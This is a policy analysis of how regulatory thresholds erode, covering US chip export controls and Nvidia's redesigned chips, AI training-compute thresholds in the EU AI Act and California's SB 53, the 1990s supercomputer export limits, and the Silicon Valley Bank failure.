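French employers and Japanese carmakers faced rules that stayed the same for years, but American export controls on AI chips have changed repeatedly. The controls mainly aimed to limit China's ability to train advanced AI, especially for military use. They changed partly because Nvidia, the leading maker of those chips, kept designing products that complied with them.

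In October 2022 the Commerce Department began requiring a licence, which it would normally refuse, for chips that reached both of two limits. The first was a processing score of 4,800, which is the chip's speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. Nvidia's A100 performed 312 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, so it scored 312 × 16 = 4,992. The second was a data transfer rate of 600 gigabytes per second between the chip and other chips, which matters because thousands of chips constantly exchange results while training a large model.

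A chip needed a licence only if it reached both limits, so Nvidia could avoid the requirement by lowering one. It sold China the A800, an A100 with its connections slowed to 400 gigabytes per second, and later the H800, a version of the newer H100 slowed in the same way. Both kept all of the processing speed that the score measured.

| Chip | Processing score | Connections (gigabytes per second) | Treatment |
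|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 600 | Over both limits of 2022 |
| A800 | 4,992 | 400 | Allowed in 2022, stopped in 2023 |
| H100 | About 15,800 | 900 | Over both limits of 2022 |
| H800 | About 15,800 | 400 | Allowed in 2022, stopped in 2023 |
| H20 | 2,368 | 900 | Designed for the 2023 limits, stopped in April 2025, allowed again in July |
| H200 | About 15,800 | 900 | Case-by-case licences from January 2026 |

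Nvidia had to do some redesign work in the first round but was otherwise little affected. Chinese buyers got chips with slower connections, which made them worse at working in large groups, and their engineers had to program around this. The United States lost about a year, during which Chinese companies could buy chips with more than three times the permitted processing score. DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800s.

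In October 2023 the department dropped the connection limit, so a score of 4,800 was enough by itself to require a licence. It also limited performance density, which is the score divided by the chip's area in square millimetres, to stop designers from packaging several small chips, each below 4,800, to do the work of a large one. A chip scoring as little as 1,600 needed a licence if its density reached 5.92. Sellers of chips below these limits had to notify the government before selling them if the chips scored at least 2,400, or at least 1,600 with a density of at least 3.2. The rule also covered Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries, so the companies couldn't avoid it by ordering through them.

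Nvidia responded with the H20, which scored 148 × 16 = 2,368 and had a density of about 2.9, both just under the lower tier. Becher's *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China* describes the H20 as specially designed to meet the export limits.

The 2023 rule had some effect, because the H20 had only about 15% of the H100's processing score and was a poor chip for training large models. But the rule didn't limit memory speed, and Nvidia shifted its effort there. The H20 could read its memory at 4 terabytes per second, compared with 3.35 for the H100. Fast memory is very useful for inference because a model has to read its parameters from memory for every token it produces. Memory speed soon became more important with reasoning models such as o1, which do much of their work at inference.

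This round cost Nvidia more. China and the other affected countries had provided 20 to 25% of its data-centre revenue, and in the following quarter China's share was in the mid-single digits. Chinese companies lost legal access to the best training chips. The American government had to keep watching for new designs. In December 2023 the commerce secretary, Gina Raimondo, warned that if a company redesigned a chip around the threshold to enable AI, she would put it under export controls the next day.

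The government did not stop sales of the H20 until April 2025, when it required a licence for any chip matching the H20's memory or connection speed. Nvidia took a $4.5 billion charge for stock and orders it could no longer use. Three months later, Becher reports, the government told Nvidia it could resume sales.

In January 2026 the Commerce Department relaxed its licensing policy instead of waiting for another redesigned chip. It began to review licence applications for the H200 case by case, where it had previously presumed it would refuse them. The H200 has the same processing score as the H100 but more memory. ABC News' *Treasury secretary says no further restrictions needed for Nvidia chip exports* (2026) reports that by May 11 the department had approved 879,868 H200s and comparable AMD chips for companies with Chinese ties, out of more than 3.4 million that Nvidia and AMD had requested.

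Few of these chips reached China at first. Quaggin (2026) reports in *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals* that an American official told Congress in July that only a "very small quantity" had arrived. China had also begun to regulate the trade, and James (2026) reports in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* that the first deliveries came in August under Beijing's own import licences. James thinks Nvidia was already too late because Chinese-made chips had taken over the market.

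Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026) reports that Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips from the H200's family to China in its third quarter and then stopped shipping them. At the end of 2026, the trade remains stopped, although an American licence is available in principle.

Chinese companies had also got around the limit on chip shipments by renting time on advanced chips in other countries over the internet, which the limit doesn't cover. In November 2026 the Trump administration moved to block such remote access to the latest chips. ABC News adds that American officials were investigating Megaspeed, a Singapore company that provided remote access, for possibly also diverting restricted chips to China, which would break the rule.

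The second rule was much harder for Nvidia to design around than the first. The H800, designed for the first rule, had the same processing score as the H100, while the H20, designed for the second, scored about 85% lower. The largest relaxation came in 2026, when the government chose to license a more powerful chip. It would therefore be too strong to conclude that the controls failed because Nvidia kept designing around them.

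### Do AI developers do this with training compute?

A developer near a compute threshold could respond in four ways. It could stop a training run at 9.5 × 10^25 operations, just below a threshold of 10^26. It could pay people to write training text instead of generating the text with a model. Under the EU's one-third rule, it could leave the last part of training to another company. Or it could train a smaller model and use more compute at inference. Most of this would probably be lawful if the developer reported its compute honestly.

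A model that ends up below a compute threshold is still poor evidence that its developer was avoiding regulation. Dean Ball, who co-wrote the proposal to regulate companies instead of models, explained why in Hyperdimensional's *Compute Thresholds are Ineffective* (2024). Many laws, including American banking law, sort companies by size, and companies generally want to grow, so a size threshold works against something they want. Developers would try to cut compute even without a law because it costs money, and a threshold gives them another reason to do so.

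Suppose, with invented figures, that a training run of 1.05 × 10^26 operations costs $100 million, and that crossing 10^26 adds $1 million in compliance costs. A better method that needs 10% less compute saves $10 million on computing. It also brings the model under the threshold and saves the $1 million in compliance costs, but the developer would have adopted it for the savings on computing alone.

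Ball gave examples of how much there was to save. The AI company Cohere had released a model that outperformed the original GPT-4 of a year earlier with, by his figures, about one-eighteenth of the parameters. A Japanese company, Sakana AI, had merged existing open models into a better one with very little new computing. He also noted that export controls gave Chinese developers an obvious reason to economise. DeepSeek-V3 fits this well. It uses 37 billion parameters for each token and trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, so its pretraining took about

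6 × (3.7 × 10^10) × (1.48 × 10^13) ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP,

a third of the EU's threshold. A shortage of chips explains that much better than a wish to avoid European paperwork.

The argument is strongest for developers who want a certain level of ability as cheaply as possible. A company at the frontier may well spend its savings on a more capable model, and Ball grants that such companies aim for massive scale. If such a company stopped at 9.5 × 10^25, it would give up ability it wanted, much as a French employer that stays at 49 employees gives up growth.

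How a regulator should respond to a model that falls below the threshold depends on why it does. If developers are splitting projects or stopping training early to stay below the threshold, the law can count the split projects as one or let officials designate a model below the threshold as covered. If developers have found more efficient methods, they aren't evading the rule, and the threshold itself has to change.

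A pile-up of models just under 10^25 or 10^26 operations would suggest deliberate avoidance, but it would be difficult to detect because there are so few models. Ito and Sallee had data on more than a thousand versions of cars a year, and Garicano and colleagues had data on about 200,000 manufacturing firms. Epoch AI had found only 24 models above 10^25 by the end of 2024. Those 24 models don't show that developers are indifferent to the threshold, because the EU's duties for such models did not apply until August 2025.

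Compute figures are also imprecise. Many are outside estimates, and the European Commission accepts an error of 30% even from developers. When Garicano and colleagues raised the measurement error in their model from 0.15 to 0.5 (on a logarithmic scale), the effect of the French threshold became almost impossible to see. The largest training runs also grow several-fold a year, so there is no stable distribution to compare the models with. The absence of a visible cluster of models just below a threshold would therefore be very weak evidence that developers aren't adjusting to it.

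Developers' plans would be better evidence. In its guidelines, the Commission asks developers to estimate compute before the main training run begins. If a developer had planned for 1.1 × 10^25 operations and stopped at 9.8 × 10^24, a regulator could ask why. If the reason was a better training method, the developer would normally have a technical record of it, such as experiments showing that the model no longer needed the extra compute.

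## Keeping the number current

When better training methods let dangerous models fall below a threshold, someone has to change it, which is often harder than choosing it was. The United States has got this wrong in two different ways. It kept adjusting a limit on exported computers for years after the limit's unit of measurement had stopped being very useful, and it raised a limit on bank size so far that a bank could triple in size and collapse without reaching it.

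### Why numbers outlive their reasons

A number stays in place by default, and changing it takes a decision that someone can block. If the number is in a statute, the change needs another majority vote, and legislators who reopen the law to correct one figure can't stop their colleagues from trying to change the rest of it.

A number in an agency's own regulations is easier to change, though not easy. *The Governance Misspecification Problem* explains that American agencies must normally publish a proposal, collect comments, publish the final rule, and wait 30 days before it takes effect. Many agencies never start this process. According to EconoTimes' *Federal Reserve Nears Basel III Proposal and GSIB Surcharge Framework*, Michelle Bowman, who heads bank supervision at the Federal Reserve, America's central bank, testified on December 1, 2026 that some dollar thresholds had not been updated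 in four decades.

Companies also build their plans around the old number. A bank that has already paid for the staff and systems a rule requires gains less from a looser rule than a rival that hasn't. A tighter rule can leave a company with products it can't sell, as happened to Nvidia when the government stopped exports of the H20.

Almost any change to a threshold creates losers, but some can object more effectively than others. If a regulator lowers a threshold, the companies it newly covers know who they are and can hire lobbyists, whereas if it raises one, the people who lose some protection usually don't know it. Thresholds that burden an organised industry are therefore likely to move mostly upward. The computer and bank limits both rose, though two cases can't establish a pattern.

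### The limit on exported computers

In 1991 the American government defined a supercomputer as a machine that could perform more than 195 million theoretical operations per second (MTOPS). Exporters needed a licence to sell these machines to many countries, because they could help design missiles and nuclear weapons. Ordinary computers soon became that fast, so successive presidents raised the limit.

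| Year | Limit (MTOPS) | Multiple of the previous limit |
|---|---|---|
| 1991 | 195 | |
| 1994 | 1,500 | 7.7 |
| 1996 | 7,000 for civilian buyers | 4.7 |
| 1999 | 12,300 | 1.8 |
| 2000 | 20,000 | 1.6 |
| 2000 | 28,000 | 1.4 |
| 2000 | 85,000 | 3.0 |
| 2002 | 190,000 | 2.2 |

Between 1991 and 2000 the limit rose by a factor of 85,000 ÷ 195 ≈ 436. Spread over nine years, that is

436^(1/9) ≈ 1.96,

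so the limit almost doubled every year. At that rate, a limit that nobody touches for three years, as happened between 1996 and 1999, ends up about 7.5 times too low.

These changes freed a lot of trade. The General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits the federal government for Congress, found that licence applications fell from 459 in fiscal year 1995 to 125 in 1997, after the 1996 increase. But GAO's *Export Controls* (1998) found that the increase relied on a university study that lacked evidence for its conclusion that nobody could control such machines any longer, and that didn't assess how countries of concern might use them.

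Congress had already responded in 1997 by requiring the president to submit a report with each increase. The report had to cover whether other countries could supply computers of that speed, every military use for them, and the effect of those uses on national security.

President Clinton announced the limit of 28,000 MTOPS in August 2000. To choose it, officials asked the industry which processors it would be mass-producing within six months. One was a 6,100 MTOPS chip, four of which would make a computer of about 24,000 MTOPS. Manufacturers also expected an eight-processor computer of 26,000 MTOPS to be widely available by early 2001, so officials set the limit slightly above that.

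This method ties the limit to the computers on the market and has little to do with their use in weapons. GAO's *Export Controls* (2000) found that the August report mentioned only 22 of the 172 military applications that an earlier government-sponsored study had found running on computers of up to 28,000 MTOPS. A computer that can help design a warhead is just as useful for that purpose once it is widely sold. The argument for raising the limit was that the government could no longer keep such computers from anyone. That can justify a higher limit, but only if it is true.

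The 2002 increase in the computer export threshold to 190,000 MTOPS rested on little evidence. A letter from an industry coalition prompted it, and President Bush's report justified it by naming ten companies that would soon sell servers with 32 Intel Itanium processors. GAO contacted all ten for *Export Controls* (2002) and found that only one, Unisys, was making such a server. Some of the others had no plans to make one because they saw no market for it. The Commerce Department had not studied foreign supply, which its officials said was because the industry had made its case informally.

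The 32-processor server averaged about 5,900 MTOPS per processor, roughly the speed of the chip that officials had expected in 2000. Most of the increase therefore came from putting more processors into one machine.

### Why linked computers defeated the limit

A buyer could also combine processors by linking many cheap computers into a cluster. A Commerce Department advisory committee reported in May 1999 that people had built clusters of up to about 70,000 MTOPS from parts anyone could buy. The limit rose to 12,300 MTOPS that year. An institute in India, one of the countries for which exporters needed licences, had also built a cluster.

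No other limit would have solved the problem, because the limit applied to each machine, while a weapons laboratory cared about the total. The fastest mass-market chip in mid-2000 ran at about 3,500 MTOPS. Twenty processors of that speed reach 70,000 in theory, though each is far below a limit of 28,000. If the government raises the limit to 70,000 to match such clusters, a buyer can link ten machines of 69,000. If it lowers the limit below 3,500, exporters need licences for ordinary desktop computers, which manufacturers sell in enormous numbers.

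MTOPS was also a poor measure of a single machine's performance. It depended heavily on the processor's clock rate and ignored how quickly the processor could fetch data from memory or exchange it with other processors. Experts at a 1997 meeting had already found that real performance differed from the calculated figure by as much as a factor of two.

Officials at Los Alamos, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, told GAO that a cluster was harder to operate than to build. A Defense Department analysis in October 2001 concluded that a cluster was not equal to a single powerful computer. GAO itself criticised the 2002 increase partly because it would let countries of concern buy machines they had struggled to build. That criticism is somewhat at odds with its finding two years earlier that the controls were ineffective. Clusters had made MTOPS useless for limiting how much arithmetic a country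 could do, but a single fast machine was still worth denying for some jobs.

In 2000 GAO recommended that a panel of experts look for a better system. The Commerce and Defense Departments replied that they were already reviewing the matter, but provided no evidence when GAO asked for it. In 2006 the government replaced MTOPS with weighted teraflops, a unit that counts trillions of floating-point operations per second. *The Governance Misspecification Problem* estimates that the controls had been badly misspecified for nearly seven years. Even then, GAO's *President's Justification of the High Performance Computer Control Threshold* (2006) found that the president's report on the new threshold didn't fully meet the requirements of the 1997 law.

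Changing the value was much easier than changing the unit. Compute thresholds for AI don't have this weakness, because they count the operations of every chip in a training run. But a regulator could make the same mistake by repeatedly adjusting the 10^26 threshold if training compute stopped being a useful guide to danger.

### The bank below the line

After the 2008 financial crisis, Congress passed the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, which required stricter standards for bank holding companies with at least $50 billion in assets. These companies had to hold more capital (the owners' money, which absorbs losses), keep more assets they could quickly turn into cash, undergo regular stress tests and plan for their own failure.

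In 2018 Congress raised the threshold from $50 billion to $250 billion and let the Fed apply the standards to banks above $100 billion. The American economy had grown by about 37% in nominal terms since 2010, so a threshold that kept pace would have been roughly $69 billion. The rest of the increase was a decision to apply strict regulation to fewer banks.

Silicon Valley Bank served technology companies and their investors. It tripled in size between 2019 and 2021, mostly on deposits too large to be fully insured, and invested much of the money in long-term securities. These lost value when interest rates rose in 2022. On March 9, 2023, customers withdrew more than $40 billion, and the bank expected to lose another $100 billion the next day. The authorities closed it on the morning of March 10. Its parent company had about $212 billion in assets, still below the new threshold.

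In its own review, the Federal Reserve put much of the blame on the bank's managers and slow supervisors, but it also blamed the weaker rules. When Congress raised its threshold in 2018, the Fed raised its own threshold for large-bank supervision from $50 billion to $100 billion. This delayed closer supervision of the bank by at least three years. The Fed would have run its first stress test of the bank in 2020 under the old rules, but under the new ones the test was not due until 2024, a year after the bank failed.

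The old rules would also have applied a stricter liquidity test, which compares a bank's liquid assets with the cash it could lose in a bad month:

liquidity coverage = liquid assets ÷ net cash outflow over 30 days under stress

A bank had to score at least 100% to pass. The Fed calculated that the bank would have scored about 91% in December 2022 and 83% in February 2023, when it was about $14 billion short. Under the new rules, the bank would have faced only a reduced test, starting in late 2023, that counted 70% of the outflow. It would have passed that test in February 2023 with a score of about 102%.

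The shortfall was real but small compared with the run. An extra $14 billion would have covered a tenth of the $140 billion that customers had withdrawn or were about to withdraw. If the old test could have saved the bank, it would have done so by making managers act earlier. The Fed said stricter requirements would probably have made the bank more resilient, but conceded that they "may not have prevented the firm's failure" (quoted in regreport.info, *Bank’s board, EGRRCPA, supervision lapses played key roles in failure of SVB*, 2023).

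The liquidity figures also depend on a less famous threshold, the one for foreign exposure. The full test had applied to banks with at least $250 billion in assets or at least $10 billion in foreign exposure, and this bank met only the second condition, from 2020. The Federal Reserve acknowledges, in the part of its review on regulation, that the bank might have kept its foreign business below $10 billion to avoid the test. That would have been bunching, which is how French employers responded to a threshold of 50 workers.

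Critics thought the review blamed the rule changes too much. Bowman, then a Fed governor, warned against using bank failures "as a pretext" for unrelated changes and asked for an independent review, according to investingLive's *Feds Bowman* (2023). According to Davis Polk's *Silicon Valley Bank failure* (2023), a law firm's analysis, the Fed's inspector general differed from the review and put more of the blame on the supervisors. He blamed the lighter rules for weak supervision only while the bank had between $50 billion and $100 billion in assets.

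Lael Brainard, a Fed governor when the 2019 rules were written, warned that they went beyond the 2018 law in ways that could leave the system "less safe", according to Vallardes's (2023) testimony to the Senate Banking Committee.

The inspector general's exception matters because banks with $50 billion to $100 billion in assets are the ones that lost closer supervision when the Fed raised its threshold. Both reviews therefore agree that raising the threshold weakened oversight of the bank while it was growing through that range. It is much less certain that stronger oversight would have saved it.

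### Ways to update a number

Lawmakers can decide in advance how a threshold will change. The main methods differ in how quickly they work, how easily companies can influence them and how likely a court is to overturn the result. The ratings below are rough judgments.

| Method | Example | Speed | Openness to lobbying | Legal risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delegated act | EU AI Act, Article 51(3) | Months | Moderate | Low to moderate |
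| Yearly recommendation | California's SB 53 | A year or more, if ever | High | Very low |
| Automatic formula | Inflation adjustment | Immediate | Low once adopted | Low |
| Expiry date | Export Administration Act | Fixed in advance | High near the deadline | High if the law lapses |
| Agency discretion | Chip export rule of 2023 | Days to months | High | Moderate to high |

Article 51(3) of the EU AI Act lets the European Commission amend the compute threshold by *delegated act*, a measure by which an executive body changes part of a law with the legislature's prior permission. The European Parliament or the governments of the member states can block the change, normally within three months. Companies can lobby all three, but the Commission only needs the other two not to object, which is much easier than passing a new law. A court could still annul the change if the Commission exceeded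 its powers.

Maldonado notes that Article 51(3) mentions improvements in both algorithms and hardware. Better algorithms are a reason to lower the threshold, while cheaper hardware is a reason to raise it if the law should cover only a few developers. The Commission would have to decide which matters more, and that decision is as much political as technical.

*Yearly recommendations* leave the decision with the legislature. SB 53 requires California's Department of Technology to recommend each year, starting by January 1, 2027, whether to update definitions such as "frontier model". Challenging a recommendation in court would achieve little, since it changes nothing by itself. But companies can lobby twice, first while the department writes the recommendation and again when legislators consider it. The presidential reports on MTOPS are a discouraging precedent, because GAO repeatedly found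 them inadequate and the limit kept rising anyway.

An *expiry date* removes the advantage of doing nothing, because the number lapses unless someone renews it. This works only if everyone would rather negotiate a new rule than lose the old one, and a company that dislikes the rule may prefer to let it expire. The Export Administration Act, the law behind the MTOPS limits, expired in August 1994, and Congress didn't revive it until late 2000. It lapsed again the following August. Presidents kept the controls in force by declaring national emergencies, so the expiry date led to years of legal stopgaps instead of a new law. A safer design would make only the number expire and set a default value to replace it.

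*Agency discretion* can be the quickest method. In October 2023 the Commerce Department issued its second chip rule as an "interim final rule", which takes effect before the agency collects comments. It also waived the usual waiting period, and the ban on selling the A800 and H800 to China took effect within a week of the announcement. *The Governance Misspecification Problem* warns that such shortcuts are limited and that courts may reject them if an agency goes too far. Export rules are also generally exempt from the usual consultation because they involve foreign affairs, but an agency regulating American developers at home would probably lack that exemption. Since 2024, courts no longer have to defer to an agency's reading of an unclear law, so a legislature that wants an agency to change a threshold should explicitly give it that power.

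An agency that can change its rules quickly can loosen them as well as tighten them, depending on who controls it. The Fed used its discretion in 2019 to lighten the rules for banks with between $100 billion and $250 billion in assets, and the Commerce Department used its discretion in 2026 to loosen export policy on Nvidia's H200 chip.

### Automatic formulas

A formula for updating the threshold avoids most of these arguments once it is in force. Each year, American regulators adjust for inflation the dollar threshold at which consumer loans become exempt from certain disclosure rules. The increase from $73,400 to $76,300 at the start of 2027 will attract little attention.

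The Fed now wants to do something similar for banks. Banking Dive reports that Bowman suggested regulators adjust thresholds by nominal GDP, the size of the economy in current dollars. In her December testimony, she described a proposal to update the fixed-dollar thresholds in the Fed's own regulations every five years. *Sen. Britt to introduce GOP-led indexing bill* (Williams, 2026) reports a Senate bill on the same subject.

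A formula leaves considerable room for argument. According to 证券时报's *美联储，酝酿大动作* (2026), a Chinese newspaper's account of a Reuters report, the Fed is considering raising its top threshold from $700 billion to nearly $1 trillion and the lower threshold for some of its requirements from $100 billion to nearly $150 billion. Only Congress can change certain others, including the $250 billion threshold. Raising the thresholds in line with GDP growth since 2019, an increase of 37%, would take $700 billion to about $960 billion but $100 billion only to $137 billion.

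The starting year matters too. If Congress had indexed the original $50 billion from 2010, the threshold would now be close to $100 billion, about the same as the Fed's lower threshold. Indexing from 2019 assumes the earlier increase set the right baseline and raises the threshold further from there.

Banks argue that the current thresholds exaggerate their risk and discourage mergers. Crossing $100 billion can cost a bank tens of millions of dollars a year. Critics reply that more mergers would reduce competition and make the financial system riskier. Indexing the thresholds to GDP makes sense if the concern is a bank's size relative to the economy, but it does little to account for how fast a bank is growing or how easily its depositors could leave, which were the problems at Silicon Valley Bank.

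The experts GAO consulted in 2000 had the same difficulty with computers. Sandia, a national weapons laboratory, described a scheme in which the government would check every six months which American processors had entered mass production and set the limit at a multiple of their speed. Others suggested requiring licences only for machines fast enough to join the list of the world's 500 most powerful. A government official objected that an index of sales had nothing to do with national security.

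A formula for AI could go wrong quickly. Suppose lawmakers had set a threshold of 10^26 operations in 2023 and multiplied it by four every year, roughly in line with growth in the largest training runs. By 2026 it would have reached

10^26 × 4^3 = 6.4 × 10^27.

Kumar and Manning forecast that only about two models would exceed even 10^27 by the end of 2026, so the law might have covered nobody. A threshold relative to the largest actual model would avoid that error, but it would stop covering older models that remained dangerous. A formula that lowered the threshold as algorithms improved would keep those models covered, but it would also cover more developers each year.

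### AI thresholds since 2025

The 2023 executive order had the most flexible threshold, since the Commerce Department could replace the placeholder of 10^26 without asking Congress. In September 2024 the department proposed a rule requiring regular reports, which used the same figure. The department had not finished the rule when President Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025. The order had lasted less than 15 months, and nobody had updated its threshold.

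A president can issue or change an executive order in a day, and the next president can revoke it just as fast. State laws are much harder to repeal, and some copied the 10^26 threshold, so it has outlasted the executive order that introduced it.

Lawmakers have since revised much else, but not the compute figures. New York's amendments kept 10^26, and the EU's threshold is still 10^25, although Erben and colleagues advised raising it. The draft Great American AI Act would put 10^26 into federal law, where changing it would normally take another act of Congress.

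Maldonado would rather have Congress direct the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a federal body, to write and regularly update a definition based on capabilities, in consultation with the industry. That would keep technical decisions away from a slow legislature. But the MTOPS limits also relied on predictions companies gave the government about their products, and in 2002 most of those predictions were wrong. The center would need its own tests and enough staff to question developers' claims.

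There is also a case for waiting. Ziosi (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, describes a dilemma in which acting too early can entrench bad policy and acting too late can leave people exposed to serious risks. SB 53 is meant to ease this dilemma by making developers disclose evidence that lawmakers can use later. Its reports could help California decide whether 10^26 still makes sense, but they come mainly from developers above that threshold. If dangerous models appear below it, the department will need other sources to find them.

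## Compute thresholds tested against the models of 2026

Kaplan (2026) disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, published on December 4, that most of the Claude models Anthropic released that year took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, which is below California's threshold. They included some models that advanced the frontier. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, thinks better algorithms have done more than extra compute to make recent models capable.

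Outsiders still have to guess which Claude models exceeded 10^26. According to *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (机器之心, 2026), a Chinese report on the disclosure, Anthropic's chief architect, Sam McCandlish, said that people often overestimate the compute behind the company's models and that many took far less than 10^26. *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, reports that he also confirmed that the figure includes reinforcement learning. In a reply to that post, Vladimir Nesov guesses that Anthropic's larger Mythos and Fable models exceeded 10^26, that Opus 5.5 probably did too, and that Opus 4.5 to 4.8 did not. He bases these guesses on prices and published training results. He had earlier guessed about 3 × 10^26 for the Opus 4 models, so his new guesses could also be wrong.

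The disclosure also casts some doubt on published counts of large models. Kumar and Manning forecast that 24 models would exceed 10^26 by the end of 2026, using a list that relies partly on outside estimates of compute. If the estimates for Claude were too high, those for other secretive developers may be too.

### A model below the line under SB 53

Suppose a company trains a new model with 8 × 10^25 operations, and the model is among the best in the world. It doesn't count as a frontier model under SB 53, because the law's threshold is 10^26 operations. The company doesn't have to publish a transparency report for it, since that duty, as National Law Review explains, applies to new or substantially modified frontier models.

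The company itself may still have duties. The California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* reproduces the definition of a frontier developer as anyone who "has trained, or initiated the training of, a frontier model" and has used, or intends to use, enough compute of their own to meet the threshold. A single training run above 10^26 operations qualifies, even if it is unfinished. The definition has no time limit, so a company that crossed the threshold once appears to stay covered, though no court has ruled on this.

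Frontier developers above the revenue threshold also need a safety framework, but the law doesn't set standards for what the framework contains, according to the California State Assembly's analysis. The framework must cover the developer's frontier models, so on a literal reading it could leave out the new model.

| Developer of the 8 × 10^25 model | Report on this model | Safety framework |
|---|---|---|
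| Has trained another model above 10^26, revenue above $500 million | Not required | Required, for its frontier models |
| Has trained another model above 10^26, lower revenue | Not required | Not required |
| Has never started a run above 10^26, any revenue | Not required | Not required |

Anthropic probably belongs in the top row. Kaplan wrote "most", which suggests that at least one Claude model exceeded 10^26, and the company's revenue is far above the limit. If so, California law requires Anthropic to have a safety framework but not to report on most of the models it released in 2026. Anthropic publishes long reports on its models anyway, but it could stop doing so for those models without breaking this part of the law.

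The bottom row is more worrying. 机器之心 reports that Kaplan expects AI to make research more productive, so that a developer may be able to stay at the frontier without any single run above 10^26. Anthropic would presumably still be covered because of its past runs. A new company that did the same would never count as a frontier developer, so it would not have to publish a framework or report serious safety incidents. Two companies with equally capable models could have quite different duties because one had trained less efficiently in the past.

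One clause in SB 53 could bring some of these models back in. The count includes the original training run and any later modifications that the developer makes to "a preceding foundation model". If a developer trains a model with 6 × 10^25 operations and then updates it four times, using 1.2 × 10^25 each time, the total is

6 × 10^25 + 4 × (1.2 × 10^25) = 1.08 × 10^26.

The last version would count as a frontier model even though no single stage of training came near the threshold. If Anthropic counted each Claude model's own training but not that of the earlier version it was built on, some of the models Kaplan described might exceed 10^26 after all.

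New York and Illinois copied the same number, so they probably have much the same gap. The European Union's threshold of 10^25 works better for these models. Nesov's revised guess is that the Opus 4 models were trained with about 8 × 10^25 operations, which is well above that threshold.

### How fast the thresholds erode

Algorithmic efficiency is how much capability a given amount of compute produces. To measure its growth, researchers need to know how much compute models from different years took to reach the same ability. This is hard because developers stop using old tests once models score nearly full marks on them. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) use a statistical model to place the ability of each AI model and the difficulty of each test on one scale. This lets them compare two AI models that never took the same test, as long as results from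 other models link the tests. They estimate that efficiency grows about sixfold a year.

If the gain is the same every year, the compute needed for a fixed level of ability falls like this:

compute needed later = compute needed at the start ÷ (yearly gain)^years

President Biden's executive order introduced the 10^26 threshold in October 2023. Three years later, at a sixfold yearly gain, the same ability would take

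10^26 ÷ 6^3 = 10^26 ÷ 216 ≈ 4.6 × 10^23 FLOP.

A developer could therefore use less than half a percent of the threshold compute to train a model as capable as those the order targeted.

Estimates from before the rise of reasoning models were closer to threefold a year, while a forum post, *Catch-up algorithmic progress might actually be 60× per year*, suggests a far higher rate. The costs below assume that a chip achieves 40% of a peak speed of 10^15 operations per second and rents for $2 an hour.

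| Yearly gain | Compute needed after three years | Cost of renting the chips |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10^26 | $139 million |
| 3 times | 3.7 × 10^24 | $5.1 million |
| 6 times | 4.6 × 10^23 | $640,000 |
| 60 times | 4.6 × 10^20 | $640 |

The bottom row can't hold over three full years, since nobody trains a model like that for $640. A commenter on the post explains that the estimate depends mainly on two models, Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3, whose developers are widely believed to have used a great deal of compute to make up for inefficient methods. Later models that caught up with them look extraordinarily efficient by comparison. The commenter expects that without those two models the method would give results close to earlier estimates.

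The post and its critic measure different things, and lawmakers might want to know both. Comparing the most efficient model of one year with the most efficient model of the next shows how fast methods improve. Catch-up progress shows how soon other developers can match the leaders' latest results with less compute. If the first model with some dangerous ability comes from a developer that used compute inefficiently, others may be able to reproduce that ability with far less compute within months.

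Even the threefold and sixfold figures need some caution. No model on the market had used 10^26 operations in October 2023, so the starting point is hypothetical. The formula also assumes that new methods reduce compute by the same proportion at every scale, which may not hold for small runs. Ho and colleagues measure general ability, and the compute a model needs to become skilled at designing a pathogen might fall faster or slower than their figures suggest.

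The direction is much more certain than the rate. Another forum post, *My picture of the present in AI*, guesses that algorithms account for perhaps 60% to 80% of AI progress, which fits Kaplan's view that they have contributed the most.

The same formula shows how many years of gains a lower threshold would offset. The compute needed for a given ability falls tenfold in about 15 months if the yearly gain is sixfold, and in about 25 months if it is threefold. Lowering the threshold from 10^26 to 10^25 would therefore make up for one or two of the three years since the executive order, which is not enough to restore the threshold's original reach.

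### Capability that the count misses

*Distillation*, in which a small model learns from a larger one's outputs, can take very little compute. Suppose a large model took 2 × 10^26 operations to train and uses 200 billion parameters for each token. Someone has it write a trillion tokens of text, which takes

2 × (2 × 10^11) × 10^12 = 4 × 10^23 FLOP,

and then trains a student with 20 billion parameters on that text:

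6 × (2 × 10^10) × 10^12 = 1.2 × 10^23 FLOP.

The total is 5.2 × 10^23, about half a percent of 10^26. The student won't match its teacher, but it will probably be much better than a model trained from scratch with the same compute. A developer that makes both the teacher and the student remains a frontier developer, but a separate company that buys the teacher's answers could stay far below the threshold.

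Distillation also complicates the efficiency estimates. Some low-compute models catch up quickly because their developers trained them on the outputs of high-compute models. Without the high-compute models, they might have needed much more compute. A threshold that covers the high-compute models therefore still covers the models in which some abilities first appear, but not the low-compute models that later acquire those abilities through distillation.

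Reinforcement learning can make a model much more capable while barely changing its pretraining loss, a measure of how badly it predicts text it hasn't seen before. Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet all had a loss of about 0.279, 机器之心 reports, but they scored 130, 132.9 and 140.5 on Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into a single score. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 had almost the same loss as each other but scored 127 and 142.5. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) cautions that the models were tested under different settings, but a gap of more than 15 points is hard to explain that way.

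SB 53 counts the compute used for reinforcement learning, but a model can still make these gains while staying below the threshold if reinforcement learning adds more ability per operation than pretraining does. Suppose a model takes 7 × 10^25 operations to pretrain, and reinforcement learning adds a tenth of that. The total is 7.7 × 10^25, still below the threshold, even if the model improves as much as OpenAI's did between GPT-4o and o1. The actual compute figures for those two models aren't public.

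Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* provides some evidence that this matters across the industry. The best score on its index grew almost twice as fast over two years as over the two years before. The speedup began in April 2024, around when developers began to rely more on reinforcement learning and reasoning models. The timing suggests a connection, though other things were also changing.

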